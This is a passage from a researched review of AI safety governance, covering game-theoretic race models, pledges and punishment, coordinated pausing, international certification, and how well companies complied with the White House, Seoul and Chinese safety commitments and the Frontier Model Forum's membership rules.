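An unsafe company is faster, so it always beats a safe rival and wins the prize in fewer rounds, which makes the prize worth more per round.

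Han and colleagues often use *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. With a disaster risk of 0.6, the table becomes:

| Its own conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Two safe companies earn 51 each, far more than two unsafe ones. But a company with a safe rival can earn 61 by skipping precautions, and one with an unsafe rival earns almost nothing unless it skips them too. Both companies therefore take a 60 percent chance of losing everything. Trust doesn't help, because a company does better by skipping precautions even when it is certain its rival will take them. If the chance of losing everything were 70 percent, an unsafe company would earn only 45.7 against a safe rival and 23.1 against an unsafe one. A company would then do better by taking precautions if it were at least 81 percent sure its rival would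 take them too.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to simulate 100 companies that compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better, with an occasional random experiment. The model doesn't assume that companies can work out the best strategy themselves. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more when half of a company's rivals are safe and half are unsafe. With that even split and a risk of 0.6, safe companies would average 25.8 and unsafe ones 45.9, so unsafe development spreads.

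If the prize is large, two thresholds divide risks into three zones. When the risk is below 1 − 1/*s*, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones. When it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe development spreads on its own. In the dilemma zone between these thresholds, companies would be better off if all were safe, but they tend to become unsafe. For *s* = 1.5, this zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78.

Retaliation in kind does not shrink the dilemma zone, although Askell and colleagues placed some hope in it. Han and colleagues tried a strategy that starts out safe and then copies the rival's previous move. Against an unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up, and so misses the prize.

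Han and colleagues regard skipping precautions in the low-risk zone as good for society, but they count only the companies' gains. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe companies earn 61.6 each and two safe ones earn 51. If each company's disaster also harmed other people by more than 53 on the same scale, safe development would be better for society overall. An AI accident would usually hurt people other than its developer, so the model probably makes unsafe development look acceptable at risks where it isn't.

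Later researchers had players run such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, a rival's last choice strongly predicted a player's next one, with a coefficient of 0.863 and a standard error of 0.123. The size of the risk had no clear effect, with coefficients of −0.142 for a maximum risk of 60 percent and −0.190 for 90 percent, neither statistically significant. If developers behave the same way, news of their rivals' actions may influence them more than warnings about danger. But players in a short game have no shareholders or safety staff. *Humans Are More Diverse*, another 2026 paper, put frontier language models into a similar race and reports in its full title that they followed "extreme policies".

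### Punishing and rewarding rivals

Han and colleagues next let safe companies punish unsafe ones by slowing them down. In practice a company might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to share research with the offender. Punishing takes effort, so it slows the punisher too.

Suppose punishment slows the unsafe company by one step per round and the punisher by 0.3. After the first round, the punisher moves at 0.7 steps per round and the unsafe company at 0.5. The punisher finishes in about 142 rounds, while the unsafe company would need 198. If punishment slows each of them by one step per round, the punisher stops and the unsafe company still wins, but in 198 rounds instead of 67. At a risk of 0.6, that delay is not quite enough to stop unsafe development from spreading.

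In most games of this type, punishment helps only if it harms the target much more than the punisher. Han and colleagues found that even inefficient punishment can help in a technology race if it is severe. If the punishing company and its target both lose so much speed that neither can ever finish, punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

Speed matters so much because the prize is far larger than any other payoff. Han and colleagues also tested a penalty that took away an unsafe company's earnings for any round in which it was caught, and their results did not change. This supports the idea of delaying the work of companies that break the rules, which Homewood and colleagues considered.

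Peer punishment has two weaknesses. First, when every company is safe, those willing to punish earn the same as those that are not, so the punishers can gradually disappear, and unsafe companies then spread again. Second, punishment that does little harm to the punisher and severe harm to the target also suppresses unsafe development in the low-risk zone. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, though how much it matters depends on the harm to outsiders, which they left out.

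A safe company could instead reward another safe company, for example by lending it staff or sharing knowledge, which speeds up the recipient and slows the giver. If the recipient gains 3 steps and the giver loses 1.5, rewarding companies gain the advantage over unsafe ones at risks above about 0.44, instead of the usual 0.78. However, punishment is at least as effective in most of the dilemma zone, and a company that accepts help without giving any always does better than one that gives it. Few rewarding companies survive for long, but while they do, they help other safe companies displace unsafe ones. Rewards also do not affect the low-risk zone, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

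### Pledging first

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let companies decide before the race whether to pledge to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both companies make it, and punishment falls only on a company that breaks it. The companies now have five strategies:

- pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a partner that breaks it;
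- pledge and keep the pledge, but never punish;
- pledge and cheat;
- refuse to pledge, and skip precautions openly;
- refuse to pledge, but be safe anyway.

Companies that pledge honestly take safety precautions only when their partner has also pledged. They skip precautions with anyone else, which greatly affects a company that refuses to pledge.

In the same worked case, at a risk of 0.6 and ignoring the small cost of pledging, two honest pledgers earn 51 each. A pledger and an open refuser both develop unsafely and earn 30.8 each. The refuser can no longer earn 61 by exploiting a careful rival, so pledging becomes the better choice even without punishment. At a risk of 0.2, an open refuser earns at least 61.6 against any rival, so refusing is the better choice. The pledge therefore leaves companies in the low-risk zone free to go fast, as Han and colleagues intended.

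Punishment is still necessary against cheats. If punishing sets each side back a full step, a cheat earns about 22 against an honest company that punishes it, while the punisher loses about 1. When half of a company's rivals are cheats and half are punishers, cheats average 26.3 and punishers 25.0, so false pledges persist. If punishing sets the punisher back only 0.3 of a step, the punisher wins the race and earns about 72, while the cheat earns about 2, and cheating collapses. Han and colleagues therefore stress that pledges need an effective way to punish violators, and suggest damaging a violator's public reputation.

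In another version of the model, an outside institution carried out the punishment, so no developer lost speed by punishing others. The results were similar, but cutting the penalty from a full step to half a step made the pledges less effective in the dilemma zone.

The pledge deters refusal because signatories will drop their own precautions if a rival stays out. That threat is troubling in a real regime. If members carry it out, everybody is less safe, but if they stay careful regardless, a refuser gets its 61 back.

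### Certifying countries

Governments can restrict trade to put pressure on those that refuse to join a safety regime, without anyone becoming less careful. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and most of the others worked at universities and research institutes.

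The organisation would set minimum safety standards, and each country's own regulator would apply them. One possible standard would require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for itself as a company and another for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not supply computing power to unlicensed developers. The organisation would check whether each country enforced the standards, and certify the countries that did.

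Trager and colleagues proposed that certified countries refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. They borrowed this arrangement from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies set standards and assess whether countries meet them.

Imposing sanctions is usually costly for a country, so each would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate, so enforcement would continue unless countries agreed to stop it. They admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch. If a key country later left, others might follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

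Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies on their behalf. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared the agency's work to lift inspection. He remarked that a notice saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not carry the same credibility as one from an outside inspector.

Yet the countries with the most advanced developers would inspect those developers themselves. Trager and colleagues chose this partly to protect trade secrets, since a government might use international inspections to learn about a rival's best companies. The permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, which makes it easier for them to run a nuclear agency together, but their interests in AI differ more. The organisation would therefore have to learn about the most important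 developers largely from governments with a reason to protect them. It would also find it hardest to withhold a certificate from the countries whose markets made the certificate valuable.

### Pausing together

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Coordinated pausing*. The paper proposed that when a company finds something dangerous in its own model and stops work, its competitors should stop too. Otherwise, the company loses ground to those that continue.

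Alaga and Schuett's scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same. The failed model's developer then contains it, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett think should perhaps be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

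They describe four versions, with increasingly independent judges:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or an outside body | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
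| Legal duty | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start but the least reliable. A developer that tests its own model can choose tests it will pass, and a single company that ignores the public could cause severe harm.

Under a pausing agreement, developers would also sign a contract with financial penalties, either with each other or with an industry body. Alaga and Schuett recommend that the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded two months earlier, require its members to commit to pausing. But a developer could still pay the penalty and carry on, and courts in many countries would find it hard to stop the developer. Lawfare notes that the risk under competition law also varies with how firmly the companies commit themselves.

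Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor model perhaps best balances what is desirable with what companies might accept. Under this model, one auditor would test every participant's models in the same way, tell all participants if a model failed, and decide when work could resume. Developers would have to give an outsider the power to cost them millions or even billions of dollars. They might agree if they trusted the auditor and their main competitors also joined. If the law required them to take part, they would have no choice, and a regulator could investigate and fine them.

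In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is easy to agree with while "sufficiently" is undefined. Alaga and Schuett leave open which test results should trigger a pause and which other models count as similar, so even a developer under the legal duty to pause would not yet know when to do so. *Response to coordinated pausing*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers who fear falling behind will want clear reasons to pause.

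### Holdouts, hidden breaches and false accusations

All this work rests on assumptions about the AI industry, and one of the most important is the size of the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, points out that existing models mostly describe winner-takes-all races, whereas several advanced AI systems might coexist. Askell and colleagues had already suggested that AI development might be an endless contest to stay ahead. Smaller and more frequent prizes would give companies less reason to gamble and more time to retaliate, so the results of Han and colleagues fit best where one breakthrough would decide the race.

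The race models also usually include only two companies. Han and colleagues say that larger races lead to the same broad conclusions, but they leave pledges among many companies to future work. With two companies, a refusal affects only one rival, but a real developer with several competitors cannot test its model carefully for one and carelessly for another. If pledges took effect only when every company signed, a single holdout would release all the others, whereas if they bound the signers regardless, the holdout would again be racing against careful companies. Few companies build frontier AI, which makes unanimity easier to reach but also means that each is large enough to undermine the agreement by refusing to sign.

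Han and colleagues also assume that each company learns what its rival did one round later and without error. In reality, a developer can drop a safety test without anyone outside noticing. Suppose an honest company discovers a cheat early in some races and never in the rest. In the worked case where the punisher loses little, the same formulas show that it must catch about 31 percent of cheats before honest companies have the advantage. That seems achievable for an auditor with good access, but not for someone relying on press releases. When punishment sets both sides back a full step, even perfect detection doesn't give honest companies the advantage.

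Journalists could supply some of the missing information. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates populations of AI developers and users in which news coverage damages the reputation of developers who put profit before safety. In the simulations, coverage can make safe development spread, but not if the reports are too unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe costs too much.

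Even a company that detects a breach may be unable to do much about it. It cannot set back a competitor's progress at will. It can withhold cooperation, which hurts only a rival that needs it, or complain to someone with more power. Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions and Alaga and Schuett's legal duty both provide that power, but they only work if governments are willing to use it against their own leading companies.

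Finally, a company may gain from punishing a rival that has done nothing wrong. Han and colleagues acknowledge that companies might slow competitors for selfish reasons, for example with cyber-attacks, but in their models only safe companies punish and only unsafe ones are punished. Suppose instead that a company falsely accuses a safe rival, and the resulting punishment slows the accuser less than the rival. The rival stops, while the accuser continues at 0.7 steps a round and takes the whole prize. It earns about 70 per round, compared with the 51 it would have earned honestly. If the punishment slows both companies by a full step, both stop and the accuser gains nothing. The penalties that work best against cheats, which slow the target severely and the punisher only slightly, therefore also give companies the most reason to make false accusations.

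Coordinated pausing carries a similar risk. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers can choose among several auditors, a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause in order to catch up. A single auditor with common tests would make this harder, since the developer could not look for a test that its own model would fail.

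## Joining by signature and joining by peer approval, 2023 to 2024

The first shared safety regimes for frontier developers began in July 2023, two months before Alaga and Schuett published their plan for coordinated pauses. None had an auditor with the power to stop a company's work. A company joined either by signing a document at the invitation of a government or an industry alliance, or by persuading its competitors to accept it into their association.

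### The White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the White House announced that these four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had made voluntary commitments, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). In September officials brought in eight more, which the White House listed as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

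The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. A signatory would:

- test its models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyber-attacks, using outside experts as well as its own staff;
- work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who find flaws;
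- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders can check a few of these promises, such as whether a company publishes a report with a new model or pays people for finding flaws. It is harder to prove that a company failed to "work toward" something, as other promises require. The promise on AI-generated content applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermark or similar marker. There is no deadline for developing one, so nobody can say when a company is late.

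The promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level or moves with each new release. If it is fixed, most major later models are covered, but if it moves, a company whose models are always behind the leading one would never have to test them.

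Companies could sign without proving anything. The commitments took effect immediately, and companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no dated deadline and no provision for checking compliance, dealing with a breach or recording a withdrawal, so if regulation never came, the commitments would rest only on the companies' word. Fortune (2023) noted that some of them called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable. The White House acknowledged that managing the risks of AI would take new laws and enforcement, and in September it described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

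### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments organised the next signing, announcing at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all seven of the first White House signatories, as well as Cohere and IBM. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, so the regime now reached Europe, the Middle East and East Asia. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025.

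The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats all eight White House promises, in the same order, as "current best practices". It adds a requirement that each signatory publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. This was the first duty in any of these regimes to have a deadline, and anyone could check on that date which companies had published.

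In its framework, the company must set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would become intolerable without further safeguards. It must then assess how close its models are to those thresholds and explain which safeguards would keep them below. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would be low enough. If no safeguard would work, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly praised this promise in a statement that the UK government published.

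But the company makes nearly all of these decisions, and one that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop. The commitments limit this freedom a little. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and define the thresholds clearly enough to assess whether a model has crossed them. It should also take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". A company can still choose a weak threshold, but critics can then challenge its stated reasoning and definitions.

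The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. This is sensible in a young field, where a test may turn out to be useless, but it makes a breach hard to define. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive can drop it, explain why and arguably remain in good standing.

The commitments also give companies discretion over outside scrutiny. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". They should explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. Some risk assessment should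 also take place before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the question that these clauses leave to each company.

As with the White House commitments, a company could sign without giving evidence of its past conduct, and the text contains no penalty for breaking the commitments. There was already reason to ask for such evidence, because four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to open their systems for testing before release, and most had reportedly not done so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough,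 it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### The Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and he doubts that the others stayed away for lack of interest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments.

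The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, organised the signing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the same ministry, announced it. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article on the country's new safety institutions, describes the alliance as part of the academy.

AGORA's English text of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) contains six promises. Companies would put a named leader and a specialised team in charge of safety, and test models before releasing or updating them. They would also protect data, secure the hardware and software that run their systems, tell users what a model can and cannot do, and carry out safety research. Singer finds some of the wording identical to the earlier Seoul text and thinks that text probably inspired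 it.

The main difference is that the Chinese signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but don't promise to stop developing a model that exceeds them. They also don't have to publish a framework. Singer suggests that the government may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to boost the economy. But the Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure, and it calls for safety measures suited to open-source models, which several signatories release.

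The text sets no deadline or penalty, and it invites "the oversight of all stakeholders" without making anyone responsible for it. Singer still thinks ministry backing gives the promises weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Working groups in the same alliance helped produce an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore treat the commitments as early notice of a law and start complying before it has to.

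These companies were already subject to a compulsory regime. China requires developers of public chatbots and image generators to register them with the government. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, compares this to licensing and counts 302 registered systems, 238 of them registered that year. Registration involves tests, but they cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. For the wider range of risks in the commitments, the state had only the companies' signatures.

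### How the Frontier Model Forum admits members

The first seven signatories of the White House commitments agreed to "establish or join a forum" for developing common safety standards. Five days later, on 26 July 2023, four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association. A company has to meet three criteria to join.

The first is the ability to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. In the founders' announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, a frontier model had to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, that would have excluded every company without the most capable model, including most of the founders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* gives a broader definition. A model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months,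 on ordinary benchmarks or in tests for dangerous capabilities. So in October 2026 an applicant would need a model better than those in wide use since October 2025. This admits companies that are close behind the leader, and the bar rises as more models reach 12 months of wide use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* says applicants must provide evidence that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy a frontier model, so a company may be able to join before it has one.

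The second criterion, a track record of safety, has three parts. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing these risks. It must provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews may delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

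The third criterion is support for the Forum's mission. Members commit to attending its workshops and other activities, and to helping fund its safety work for at least three years.

The safety criterion requires much more than a signature. A company that has never written a safety policy or let an outsider test a model should fail it. But the criterion mostly requires what Homewood and colleagues class as structural and procedural information, and an applicant could satisfy it with a well-designed review process that had never delayed anything. There is no published minimum for the quality of the guidelines, the number of outside tests a company must allow or its response to bad results. The chemical industry's codes had a similar gap.

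Competitors seem to have the final say on who joins the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has an executive director, Chris Meserole, and an operating board of member representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows one director from each of the six members, most of them from policy or public affairs departments. A company that wants to join can write to an email address on the membership page. The page gives no voting rule, timetable, right of appeal, or procedure for reviewing or expelling a member. FINRA, by contrast, publishes its standards and allows appeals.

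On 20 May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum announced its first new members, Amazon and Meta, one day before both companies signed the Seoul commitments. They had to show that they were building toward or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safeguards in development. The Forum stated that all members had met these requirements, although the founders had no existing members to judge them. It published none of the evidence from Amazon or Meta, so outsiders can't tell how strict these requirements were.

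The Frontier Model Forum has added no more members. The news list in its *Publications*, which goes back to July 2023, includes no refusals or expulsions either. Perhaps nobody else applied, or the Forum turned applicants away privately or discouraged others from applying. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had the same six members, all American companies. Ten of the original Seoul signatories, including xAI and Mistral, were still not members.

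| Companies | White House, 2023–2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Forum, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere, IBM, Inflection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Yes | No | No | No |
| G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI | No | Yes | No | No |
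| Zhipu | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and 13 other Chinese companies | No | No | Yes | No |

### What the Forum's members gain

Membership is cheap for companies of this size. Members' fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, an average of about $500,000 per member.

In return, members may benefit most from each other's warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that in March 2025 all members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and signs that a model has a capability that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum and the companies' experts and lawyers took about a year to settle the scope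 and the legal protections. Sharing was at first restricted to members.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so a member that hears of it early can fix the problem before many people exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also developed guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures for how much each company contributed and no examples of harm that a warning prevented.

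Sharing is voluntary, so a member can learn from the others' warnings and keep quiet about its own problems. Mutual help had the same weakness in the simulations by Han and colleagues. In practice the incentive to keep quiet may be weaker, since a company that never contributes would probably get a bad reputation among its five partners.

The agreement also isn't designed to reveal broken promises. It covers dangers in models and attacks on them, so a member could honour it while skipping a test that its own safety framework requires. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and warned that confusing the two could produce schemes "too narrow to enable meaningful oversight".

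Members also help write the advice that others follow. In November 2024, while the Seoul signatories were preparing their safety frameworks, the Forum published a brief on what these should contain. Later publications covered capability tests, thresholds and third-party assessments. In March 2025 it set out members' preliminary thinking on which results of biological safety tests companies should publish, which they should show only to trusted experts and which they should keep private. The Forum also comments on draft government standards, though it has a policy against lobbying. Its members know these subjects well, but a company that helps define good practice is less likely to find its own practice falls short.

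The Forum pays for some work that could embarrass its members. Its four founders and several philanthropies set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test on laboratory work with viruses, which outsiders can use to check whether a model gives dangerous help. An independent body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so an association of developers now manages money meant for independent evaluation of their models.

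### Wide entry or strict entry

At least 39 companies signed one or more of the three sets of commitments, and six belong to the Forum. The commitments include companies that their rivals might never have invited. xAI, for example, promised at Seoul to publish thresholds and to stop if it could not keep a model below them, and the public can hold it to that. But a careless company could sign as easily as a careful one, so the commitments do little to prevent adverse selection, except where a company would suffer from publicly missing a deadline.

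Peer approval gives the Forum a chance to reject such a company before it joins. Engineers at a rival laboratory would recognize a serious safety review and know which parts of a policy were padding. The Forum has not said publicly whether it uses engineers this way.

Excluding a company can also endanger its users, because its models may have the same weaknesses as members' models and it may hear of them late. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. That would let it stay strict about membership without withholding warnings that could protect a competitor's customers.

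Rivals can also misuse their position as judges. They could keep out a newcomer that threatens their business, which is the abuse Pitofsky warned about. Or they could tolerate a member's misconduct because they want the same tolerance later, or because losing one of six members would damage the Forum's income and standing. A voting rule, written reasons and an independent appeal would help against unfair exclusion, since a rejected company has reason to appeal. These safeguards would do much less about tolerated misconduct, because if the members all agree to overlook a breach, nobody inside the Forum has a reason to appeal.

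## Whether signatories kept their commitments, 2024 to 2026

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments provided for checks, so academics and campaign groups assessed compliance themselves, relying mostly on what the companies chose to publish. They found large differences between companies and many commitments that outsiders could not verify.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight promises into 30 requirements, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and gave a company a point for every requirement its own documents showed it had met. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three requirements: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. Two of the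 researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

The researchers counted only what companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four points, or 13 percent.

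Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives an average of 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because it lists Palantir once with no points and once with full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The next lowest average, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

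Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, the highest average for any commitment. This figure is inflated because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reports, obliges a company to publish anything. A company might protect its weights very well without publishing the details, since a detailed description would help a thief. It might also have shared warnings with officials in confidence. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect.

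A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it broke a security commitment, but much stronger evidence that it broke a commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Even so, for each of the three security requirements, at least one company published evidence that it had met it, so companies that published nothing about security chose not to.

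High scores need the same caution, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't show whether signing changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. Partly to answer that question, the researchers recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did about each promise.

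The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other signatories averaged 41 percent. These two comparisons are nearly the same, because the July group consisted of the six companies now in the Forum plus Inflection, which scored 37 percent. The scoring method also explains part of the gap, because the Forum requires applicants to publish safety guidelines and one of the 30 points went largely to its members. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first signatories' businesses better, which would explain the result even if signing early and joining the Forum had no effect.

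### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. It was due when the summit in France opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before they signed, so the promise meant little extra work for them. The deadline seems to have prompted some of the others, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of that February.

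xAI produced only a draft in time. It said it would revise the document within three months, missed that date as well, and published a full version in August 2025. Nvidia, one of the four companies that joined after the summit, was still without a framework in an early copy of the list kept by METR, but appears among the twelve companies with one in the edition of *Common Elements* that METR published in March 2025.

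The number then stopped growing. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve, and compared what they contained, including the thresholds and stopping conditions that the Seoul text had asked for. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three. Together with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the companies that had published nothing, the comparison divides the 20 signatories as follows:

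| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A framework without at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document that did not fully meet the promise | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

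*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories did not honour the commitment. That total evidently includes IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

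Assessments that also considered quality were harsher. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories and found that ten had failed to publicly fulfil some part of the promise. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Six of the original signatories had no framework for severe risks, so the other four of the ten, including Meta and xAI, had probably published something that fell short.

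Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism was that the commitments were so vague that no one could predict what a company would do, or check afterwards whether it had done what it promised. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues identified only two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had committed to outside reviews of their compliance.

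### Grades from the AI Safety Index

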